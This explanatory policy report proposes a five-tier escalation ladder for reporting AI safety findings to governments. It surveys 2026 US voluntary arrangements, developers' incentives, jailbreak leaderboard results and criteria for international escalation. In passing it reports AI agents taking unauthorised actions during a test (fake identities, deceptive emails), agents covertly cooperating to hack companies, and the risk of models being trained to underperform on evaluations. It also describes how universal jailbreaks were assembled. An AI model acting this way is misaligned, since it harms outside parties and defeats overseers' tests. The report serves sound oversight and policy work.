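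The 80% figure may also be unreliable if a jailbreak has already got past the classifiers, because tightening them may then prevent far less harm than expected. Identity checks may work better, because they don't depend on recognising a dangerous request.

When the reported harm is very large, a rumour could be enough to shut down a model. If the harm would be $5 billion a day, suspension becomes the cheapest option once the chance that the report is right exceeds 1.9%. A ladder can guard against this by requiring minimum evidence before a government can order suspension, such as a demonstration that a second team has reproduced. The developer could apply a partial measure while that team worked.

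The two sides would also be tempted to choose different numbers, since a developer bears much of the loss from a suspension and officials get the blame for an attack. Before a particular model is at stake, they should agree on how to estimate the losses from each.

### An illustrative five-tier ladder

The example ladder below, written for an American developer, combines these measures with the deadlines and rules from other fields. Its tiers run from 0 to 4, like the levels of Anthropic's jailbreak scale, but cover every kind of finding. Each deadline starts when a responsible employee first sees the evidence.

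| Tier and typical findings | First notice | Developer's response | Government's response | Who decides | Step-down rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, Record:** a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new; a near miss that a control stopped | In a monthly list, to CAISI | Watch for misuse | Look for patterns across developers | Developer | Case closes after 90 days without new evidence |
| **1, Repair:** a small gain for attackers; a near miss that only luck stopped | 7 days, to CAISI | Patch the flaw or tighten classifiers | Test the repair on request | Developer | Repair passes an agreed test |
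| **2, Limit:** a serious gain for one kind of attack; a test that can't rule out a capability threshold | 72 hours, to CAISI and the NSA | Limit the feature, or internal use of an unreleased model | Repeat the test within 5 days; start warning defenders | Developer, after consulting CAISI | Limit ends after 30 days unless CAISI gives written reasons to keep it |
| **3, Verify:** a universal jailbreak in a dangerous field; an agent that breaks into an outside system | 24 hours, to CAISI and the NSA | Restrict dangerous functions to verified users; stop the tests involved | Repeat the test within 3 days; harden likely targets | Developer; the Commerce Secretary if it refuses | Restriction ends after 14 days unless the Secretary renews it in writing |
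| **4, Suspend:** a tier 3 jailbreak that attackers have; stolen weights; continuing loss of control | 2 hours, to a duty officer who alerts CAISI, the NSA and the police | Suspend the affected access or halt the affected training | Run an emergency response; hear the developer within 48 hours | Developer at once; otherwise the Commerce Secretary, on testers' written advice | Order ends after 7 days unless the Secretary renews it on current evidence |

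This role assumes Congress or the courts will confirm that the Secretary can issue such orders. Until then, the orders would work only if the developer agreed to follow them.

If the two sides' ratings differ by two tiers or more, the tier 2 measures could apply while a named third party repeats the test. Once the sides agree on a tier, only new evidence should lower it, much as the calculated score on Anthropic's scale serves as a floor.

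The expiry dates put the burden on whoever wants a restriction to continue. For repairs, the two sides also need a test that the developer can pass. Ruling out all jailbreaks is impossible, so they could require 300 attempts without a success. If the attempts are independent, passing would give about 95% confidence that the attack works less than 1% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. Testers would have to vary the attack, because real attackers will. The test should also cap the share of harmless requests that the new safeguard blocks. The government should be able to reopen a closed case, as the Commission can under its July rules if it relied on misleading information or the risk has changed significantly.

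### Three findings on the ladder

Suppose a researcher gets a coding assistant to explain a flaw that free scanning tools already detect. This minor jailbreak belongs in tier 0, so the developer adds it to its monthly list and watches for misuse. If another researcher later shows that the same prompt makes the model find serious unknown flaws in widely used software, the case moves to tier 2, and a new 72-hour deadline starts with that demonstration.

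The rule on disagreements would have applied to the June jailbreak, which Anthropic would probably have put in tier 0 and officials in tier 3 or higher. Fable 5 would then have lost some cyber functions for a few days while a third party repeated Amazon's work, but people could have kept using it for everything else.

Next, if a trusted tester demonstrates a universal jailbreak for biological weapons at 10 a.m. on a Monday, the finding goes into tier 3. That afternoon, the developer restricts detailed questions about laboratory biology to verified researchers. It must tell CAISI and the NSA by 10 a.m. on Tuesday, and CAISI then has until Friday morning to repeat the test. Meanwhile, officials can contact the companies that make DNA.

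The $5 billion row in the table doesn't justify suspension in this case, because it assumes that attackers can use the jailbreak. On Monday only the tester and the developer know the prompt, and the expected harm is much lower while it stays secret. If the prompt appears online on Saturday, the case moves to tier 4, and the developer has two hours to send a new notice. It would also have to block biology requests from everyone, or suspend the whole model if it can't reliably separate those requests from others.

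*Stolen weights* go straight to tier 4, but suspending public access would do little, because the thief can run a private copy. The developer should first shut the intruder out. It should also halt training on the affected systems, since the intruder could steal the next model too. The government can try to trace the copy, warn the organisations the thief is most likely to attack, and help them fix their systems.

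Other models may need attention too. In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a different company's filters. That company considers keeping its model available to approved customers but decides against it because the leaked model could help attackers break into those customers' accounts.

A step-down rule can't depend on recovering stolen weights, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone. Each measure needs its own end condition. Training can resume once an outside security team confirms that the intruder no longer has access. The defensive work should continue until the likely targets have made their repairs, or until other widely available models have the same abilities, at which point the danger remains but the theft no longer adds much to it.

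### Where the ladder could fail

Fixed rules will fit some cases badly. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a mixture of automatic and manual triggers. Automatic triggers suit fast failures and ensure that a company keeps its commitments, while people need to step in if the monitoring misses something or the decision needs careful thought. On the ladder, the notices and expiry dates should be automatic. A developer could be allowed to replace one measure with another that reduces the risk as much, provided it gives its reasons in writing.

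Duties also give developers a reason to argue for a lower tier. They will argue hardest where the cost rises most. On the invented figures, moving from verified access to suspension raises the daily cost from $1 million to $20 million, so the third party's judgement matters most at the boundary between tiers 3 and 4. Intermediate steps, such as suspending one function or one region, would make each cost increase smaller and give developers less reason to dispute the tier. The same tiers should apply to every developer, or a company that rates its own findings honestly could lose customers to one that doesn't.

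Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are a harder problem. O'Brien and colleagues exclude them from their framework because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". The developer can't patch a copy on someone else's computer, tighten its classifiers or check who is using it. The EU can ask for a recall, and companies that host the model can stop offering it, but copies already downloaded will keep working. After release, the ladder can therefore require little of the developer, and mostly the government's obligations remain.

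For open-weight models, most of the ladder has to apply before release. A developer could first offer the model only through its own servers for, say, 60 days, and publish the weights only if no finding in tier 2 or above remained unresolved. Testers would also have to study the model without its outer safeguards, since users can remove those from their own copies. These rules would delay researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and would not bind developers outside the agreement. They would still help catch some dangers while the developer could address them.

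Suspension can also hurt people who depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic damage. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other systems relied on them. Anthropic also switched off Fable 5 when it was only three days old. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and power companies had used for a year would be much more dangerous.

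Developers can reduce this danger by listing safety-critical customers in advance, keeping an older model ready for them, and writing the possible restrictions into their contracts. Anthropic already sends requests that Fable 5 blocks to Claude Opus 4.8, so a similar fallback for a whole model seems feasible. Customers should rehearse the switch, because an older model may handle their work differently. Some customers may need continued access to the suspended model. Attackers could steal any of these accounts, so the list of exceptions should be short and its users should expect closer monitoring.

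## What have developers and governments agreed voluntarily, and would it hold?

No American developer or agency is publicly known to have signed a ladder like the one above. Between June and September 2026, developers and the government made looser voluntary arrangements: an executive order, an unpublished framework for carrying it out, a set of commitments from Anthropic, and a two-page accord between the White House and six companies. These give officials earlier access to new models and commit companies to more internal checks. But the known parts set no deadline for reporting a finding and don't commit the government to any particular response.

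### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported for AP in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that Trump had postponed a ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified cyber test, which the NSA's director uses to identify "covered frontier models". The test measures only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

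Developers can ask whether a model they are still building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom they choose together with officials. Government access could therefore start much more than 30 days before public release, although press reports often describe it as starting 30 days before. For example, if a company wanted a few banks to have its model on March 31, officials could start testing on March 1, and the public might not get the model until May.

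The order also creates a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate their search for software flaws and decide which patches to release first. It is meant for flaws in ordinary software, so it doesn't clearly cover jailbreaks. It would still be useful after a serious jailbreak, because its members should already know which systems most need repair. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, which may be why White House officials sent Amazon's chief executive to Scott Bessent in June.

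Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He did not break the order, because the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, and he relied on export control law. The order calls for rules on confidentiality and on how the government may use a model, but it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A developer that opened its model to officials could not sue under the order if they ignored those rules.

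### The framework the White House kept private

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework with developers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on August 3 that they had met the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The next day, White House staff briefed a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Officials told them that the text would stay private, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

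Outsiders know about the framework mostly from people at the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the company's employees have limited access. Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review, so no single office is responsible for it.

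The limits on employees could help prevent another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, in which an unreleased research model did most of the damage. They could also stop a company's safety team from looking for jailbreaks in the last month before release, unless the framework exempts the team.

The framework also leaves out open-weight models. In theory, a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse, but few companies would give away their best model to escape a voluntary review. The exclusion matters more because it covers the Chinese open models that, as Nolan points out, worry Washington most.

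Nothing reported about the framework deals with a flaw that someone finds after release, so it would probably have made little difference in June.

### What secrecy does to a ladder

The order classifies only the test and the threshold, and there is a good case for keeping both secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the review, and the threshold might reveal which attacks the NSA finds hard to stop. A White House official acknowledged to Axios that the framework itself was not classified, but added "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

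People outside the agreement also have to plan around it. An outside tester who finds a jailbreak at night needs to know which office will take the report. A hospital needs to know how much notice it would get before officials suspend a model it uses. Allied governments need to know whether they can qualify as trusted partners, which was unclear according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). American nuclear plants use public emergency classes, and the surrounding counties base their own plans on them.

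Secrecy also makes the agreement hard to enforce, because outsiders can't tell whether either side has broken it. The Next Web argues that the secret thresholds and the 30-day preview together create a gate that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will be covered, and that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. Companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

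People with differing views on AI regulation criticized the decision. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks the administration is moving toward a more burdensome policy than Biden's, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who wants binding federal oversight, argued that the work belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

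The government could publish most of the framework without revealing the test. An attacker would learn very little from the contact office, deadlines, possible responses and conditions for ending a restriction.

### Anthropic's commitments of June 30

On the day the Commerce Department lifted the June controls, Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

1. **Early access.** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
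2. **Information about safeguards.** Besides its promise to notify officials "quickly" of significant jailbreaks, Anthropic will share its reports on attackers before it publishes them, and join the clearinghouse.
3. **Joint research.** It will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and provide computing power for official tests.
4. **A common standard.** It will work with the government and other developers on voluntary standards for security and testing.

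The first commitment goes further than the executive order, because it includes safeguards and isn't limited to cyber skills. The second is the closest to an escalation ladder, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant. In June it considered Amazon's jailbreak minor, so it's not clear that this commitment would have required it to tell anyone. The timing is also vague, since "quickly" could mean an hour or two weeks.

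Anthropic made these commitments unilaterally and under pressure, and the government published no promise in return. Anthropic wanted the arrangement to change and called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls what appears to be the same document the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

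*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company sets up controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to keep the model from hacking other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor does its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

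These checks would support a ladder, since a company has to notice a problem before it can report it. But the reports go to the company's own board. Neither Mascellino nor Duball mentions severity tiers, a notification deadline, or a government response to findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", and officials announced no way to enforce it.

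Less than two weeks later, the Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate disclosure, so the White House evidently wanted something it had not asked for in September.

In the newest pledge, a British one from December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible development, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit, drafted the principles after King Charles invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland.

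The table compares the three American arrangements with the six parts of a ladder. The framework may contain more than its first column shows.

| Part | Order and August framework | Anthropic's commitments | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model passes a classified cyber threshold | A "significant" jailbreak or pattern of misuse | No trigger for telling the government |
| Severity tier | Covered or not covered | None, though Anthropic is drafting a scale separately | None reported |
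| Notification deadline | None known for findings | "Quickly" | None reported |
| Recipient | Several agencies | "Appropriate government counterparts" | The company's board |
| Response | Government tests the model and helps choose early users | Anthropic shares its new safeguards for testing | The company fixes the problem |
| Step-down rule | Early access lasts up to 30 days; none known for restrictions | None | None reported |

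### Why a developer might keep quiet

A developer that reports a serious flaw risks an order that takes away its customers, and creates a document that others may want to use against it. Ropes & Gray warns that someone could later subpoena information a company shares with the clearinghouse. Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and notes that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

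A rough calculation with invented numbers helps to compare the possible remedies. Suppose a company finds a serious jailbreak that no law requires it to report. It thinks a report has a 20% chance of leading to an 18-day suspension, which would cost $20 million a day, or $360 million in total. If it keeps quiet, officials have a 25% chance of finding out anyway. They would then be angrier, so the chance of a suspension would rise to 50%.

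The expected cost of reporting is 0.20 × $360 million = $72 million. The expected cost of silence is 0.25 × 0.50 × $360 million = $45 million, so silence is cheaper. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $72 million | $45 million |
| A $1 million fine if officials discover the silence | $72 million | $45.25 million |
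| A $200 million fine instead | $72 million | $95 million |
| Whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 50% | $72 million | $90 million |
| Limits on orders cut the chance that a report leads to a suspension to 5% | $18 million | $45 million |

A fine as small as California's maximum for one violation barely changes the result. A much larger fine would work, as would better protection for whistleblowers or firm limits on what officials can do after a report. The limits have the further advantage of reducing the risk of reporting honestly, rather than adding to the risk of staying silent.

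The calculation leaves out conscience, reputation and the harm that an early warning could prevent. Companies do report bad news without the threat of a fine, as OpenAI did when it announced that Astra might be dangerous. An agreement is more likely to fail when the news is worse and comes at a more awkward time, such as the week before a major release.

### What governments fear

Officials depend on developers for most of what they know. Trump told reporters on the day of the accord that it was very hard to have someone "get into these models" because they are so complex. Officials may have to explain to the public why they did nothing if a company reports late, and they can't tell a minor problem from an emergency if it reports too little. Officials who worry about either are more likely to make sweeping demands like the one in October, which make companies more cautious about what they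 share.

Governments can also cause incidents. In July, while UK AISI was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. A government that holds an unreleased model for 30 days could have a similar accident, so a ladder should also require testers to tell the developer and anyone affected, by the same deadlines that apply to companies.

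### The supply chain dispute

Earlier in 2026, the administration had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of government work. It did so during a dispute over the terms for military use of Anthropic's models, not in response to a jailbreak. The designation still matters for reporting, because a company in such a dispute has reason to fear that officials will use its safety reports against it.

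Technical staff on the two sides can evidently cooperate while their leaders are fighting. Anthropic says it spent the ten weeks before June 30, so from about April 21, working closely with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the approach behind the June order.

But this cooperation did not protect Anthropic on June 12 or reassure officials, who had complaints about how the company expanded access to Mythos. Good working relationships are therefore a weak basis for a ladder. It would be safer to restrict how officials can use a report. For example, an agency could be allowed to use a report to test a model and warn defenders, but not to decide who gets a defence contract. Anthropic's relationship with the administration was unusually bad, so other developers may worry less about this, but they can't be sure they will stay in favour.

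### Protecting the report but not the conduct

California's public records exemption stops a journalist from requesting incident reports, but it doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering a company to hand them over. A 2015 federal law on sharing cybersecurity information may offer more protection against lawsuits. Ropes & Gray advises companies to check that what they share with the clearinghouse qualifies. A report of a jailbreak for biological weapons probably would not, since it has little to do with cybersecurity.

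Congress could protect a developer's report without excusing what the developer did. Suppose a developer tells CAISI that its agent broke into a supplier's network because someone forgot to switch on a control. The supplier could still sue, obtain the developer's logs and question its engineers, but it could not use the notice as an admission of fault. The developer would lose this protection if the notice was late or knowingly false.

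The protection would make it harder for some victims to prove their case, which is a good reason to keep it narrow. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, considers strong legal liability essential for reducing harm from AI. A general amnesty for anything a company reported would remove much of the pressure that liability creates.

### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers can tell officials what a company has left out. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' concerns about its models' security months before the Hugging Face break-in.

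California's SB 53 protects some of these people. Suppose an engineer at a large developer learns that her managers have decided not to tell the government about a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The law doesn't require them to report it, so she can't accuse them of breaking it. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, the law protects her only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and she has reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, poses a specific and substantial danger.

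LawAI expects the law's high threshold for deaths and damage to discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the likely harm from a new kind of AI risk that precisely. An outside contractor who found the jailbreak would have no protection, although developers often use contractors to attack their models. New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors, as well as reports of danger to a single person.

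The engineer would be in a much better position if her company's safety framework committed it to telling CAISI about such jailbreaks within 24 hours. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so any employee could then report a broken commitment and be legally protected, though contractors would still lack that protection.

Large developers must also give the employees covered by the catastrophic risk rule an anonymous internal channel. Someone who uses it gets monthly updates, and the board hears about the reports every quarter. A whistleblower who faces retaliation can sue for damages, but the state can fine the company only $10,000. LawAI sees a further weakness, which is that officials may be unable to act on a report. California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make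 a company change its behaviour.

### Outside scoring and published figures

The accord's outside auditors could also score findings, or at least check a sample of the company's own scores. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that rates its jailbreaks more severely than it would like. CAISI could instead assign an auditor from an approved list, with the company still paying. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* goes further and calls for independent examiners inside the companies. It compares them to the Pentagon staff who work in defence contractors' factories and oversee production.

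Published statistics would let outsiders check whether a ladder was working, but simple counts could mislead them. OpenAI's count of 80 losses of control could reflect weak controls, good monitoring or both. It would be useful to publish the delays in discovery and reporting as well, and how often an outside scorer raised each company's ratings.

The government should publish figures about itself too, such as how often it repeated a developer's test on time and how long its restrictions lasted. Figures that would point to a company with an unrepaired flaw could be published after the flaw is fixed.

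### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and easy to change. Officials and companies finished the framework in 60 days, whereas CISA's rule on reporting cyber incidents has taken years. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September that technological progress had helped make the solutions in an earlier House report on AI "obsolete". SB 53 also became outdated quickly, as its definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

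Companies can also volunteer things that would be hard to specify in a law, such as Anthropic's offer of engineers and computing power. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute sees the September accord as a positive step towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). A federal law may not come soon anyway, since Trump opposes one and Congress can't agree.

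There is some evidence that developers cooperate without a legal duty. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. But both companies had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market, so it is hard to know whether they would have been as helpful otherwise.

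A voluntary promise can also acquire some legal force. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what similar companies do. If the largest developers all hire outside auditors, a developer that doesn't may look careless. The law firm Ropes & Gray expects voluntary frameworks to become standards for judging negligence when enough companies join. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a promise, but it can't easily do so if the promise was never published.

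### The case for law

Developers can withdraw from a voluntary agreement or never join, and those that stay may lose customers to competitors outside it. A law would apply to all developers. It could also set fines large enough to deter violations, and it could protect reports in court, which a company and an agency can't do by agreement.

A law could also bind the government. Officials can promise not to restrict a model without a hearing, but the next Commerce Secretary could ignore that promise, and Executive Order 14409 would not protect the developer. Congress could require evidence, a hearing and an expiry date for any emergency order. Developers might accept stricter reporting duties in exchange, because an unpredictable order can cost them far more than notifying CAISI.

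The stronger case is for a short law that leaves the details to agreements. The law would require every developer to report a few findings, such as stolen model weights and universal jailbreaks that unlock help with weapons of mass destruction. It would also set the reporting deadline, who receives the reports, and the limits on emergency orders. Developers and agencies could then revise the tests and the boundaries between tiers as models improve.

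Until such a law exists, CAISI and one or two developers could sign and publish a one- or two-page agreement. The developers would promise to report the listed findings within 24 hours, and CAISI would promise to repeat their tests within a few days. CAISI cannot bind the Commerce Secretary, so the Secretary would also have to sign and agree to hear the developer within 48 hours of any emergency order.

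## Who else should be told when a finding crosses companies or borders?

An agreement between CAISI and one or two developers would leave out competitors whose models may have the same weakness, and foreign governments whose citizens may be at risk. Australia, for example, waited a month to hear from OpenAI about the Medicare breach. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside companies. An early warning from either company would have given the other a reason to check its own tests.

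### How far safeguards differ

In July 2026 FAR.AI attacked four companies' flagship models in the same way and compared the results. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe combining 67 simple techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,500 possible jailbreaks. They generated 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

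They first tried each combination on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If a combination worked on at least half the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on a full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in any one field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
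|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

For Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, as were more than three quarters of the combinations the tester chose. These counts are probably too low, because the automated graders missed about 24% of the successful attacks in a sample that people also checked. But the cost estimates are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools. The researchers also did not check whether the models' answers were accurate, so an attacker who spends $58 to make a model cooperate may still not get a working weapon.

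A test that finds no universal jailbreak is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. FAR.AI found none for the older GPT-5.5 either, although UK AISI had found one within six hours in April. FAR.AI had left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and such attacks are often stronger.

Suppose only Anthropic had agreed to a ladder, and a tester found a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Fable 5. Anthropic would restrict biology requests to verified users, and some attackers would move to a model with weaker safeguards. The restriction would still be worthwhile if Fable 5 could give help that the other model couldn't, so *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* slightly overstates the problem when its subtitle calls frontier AI "only as safe as its weakest model". But the subtitle is about right for dangerous help that several models can give.

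The weakest model can also change within months. The biological jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5, though the newer model did no better in the other four fields. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a security vendor's ranking that uses a different test, puts the still newer Grok 4.7 High in third place. A ladder should therefore cover every frontier developer, rather than adding whichever one did worst in the latest test.

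Even a ladder that bound all four companies would not cover models whose weights anyone can download. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that the safeguards of China's DeepSeek-V4-Pro were brittle. In the July study, FAR.AI used a jailbroken version of that model to write the sample answers for its grading guide. F5's *capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* ranks another Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, fourth of 31 for capability but 24th for security.

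### What developers tell each other

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share such findings since March 2025. It covers flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as groups trying to break into a model, and dangerous capabilities. Members can use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, developing new tests and preparing for incidents.

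The list does not include warning a government. If Microsoft received a report about a jailbreak that also worked on its own model, it could fix the model, but it is unclear whether it could forward the report to CAISI. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't check whether forwarding is allowed or how the Forum enforces the terms.

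According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have used the scheme to exchange security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They have also used the shared material to write guidance and build test data for biological and cyber requests that could be harmless or harmful. The update doesn't state how many reports there were, how long they took to arrive or how many repairs followed. It is also unclear whether Amazon used the scheme for its June report to Anthropic.

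FAR.AI's results suggest that sharing findings is not enough. Google had belonged to the scheme for 16 months when FAR.AI broke Gemini 3.1 Pro with kinds of attack other developers already defend against. Google may not have received the relevant reports before it released the model, but a ladder would have given it a deadline to respond once it had them. SpaceXAI, whose Grok did worst, is not a member.

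The Forum plans to extend the scheme to other frontier developers first and is exploring how to share with governments. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that an Nvidia-backed group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, has announced a separate Shared AI Findings Exchange. Together, the two exchanges could reach more companies if they pass urgent reports to each other.

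### Does antitrust law get in the way?

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an investigation may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration without replacing them (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026). In February 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours free markets, wants it to include safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity (*CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*).

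The worry became more concrete on September 18, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs say this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). OpenAI had also been in private contact with Anthropic and Google. Its policy chief said that week that it had been working with them on safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

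Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one (both are quoted in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The head of the Federal Trade Commission doubted the companies' sincerity (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The administration later called their request "moat-digging", a way to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

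Several lawyers think the companies don't need an antitrust exemption. Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work under existing law than the debate suggests.

A ladder can avoid most of the antitrust problem by having companies share warnings but decide separately how to respond. For example, Anthropic could tell Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, and each could then decide what to restrict without competing any less. Agreeing to hold back their next models until March, however, would reduce competition between them. The plaintiffs make a similar distinction and don't object to a company slowing down on its own, Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit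 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Each developer should therefore sign its ladder with the government rather than with its competitors, and warnings between companies should leave out prices and release dates.

### When to involve other countries

A national ladder also needs a rule for informing other governments. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a series of checks with three possible outcomes: escalate the case internationally, send an alert that offers information or help, or take no international action.

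1. Officials ask whether AI helped to cause the incident. If they are unsure, they keep the case open while they find out.
2. They check whether the case belongs to an excluded field. Some laws exclude military systems, but this proposal excludes nothing.
3. They escalate immediately if a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They do the same if someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained, or if a developer can't confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system.
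4. Otherwise, they look for incidents with the same root cause in the past 30 to 90 days and assess them together.
5. They rate each kind of harm as negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) or catastrophic (5). A 4 or 5 leads to escalation.
6. If the harm is less serious, they still escalate when it has occurred in at least two countries. They also escalate if it is spreading across borders and either can't be reversed or can't be stopped without action abroad.
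7. They escalate a contained incident if its permanent damage has consequences for other countries.
8. They send an alert about a near miss that could have caused severe harm, if other developers or countries may have the same weakness.

The researchers tried the checks on ten real cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. One escalated case involved state-backed hackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries.

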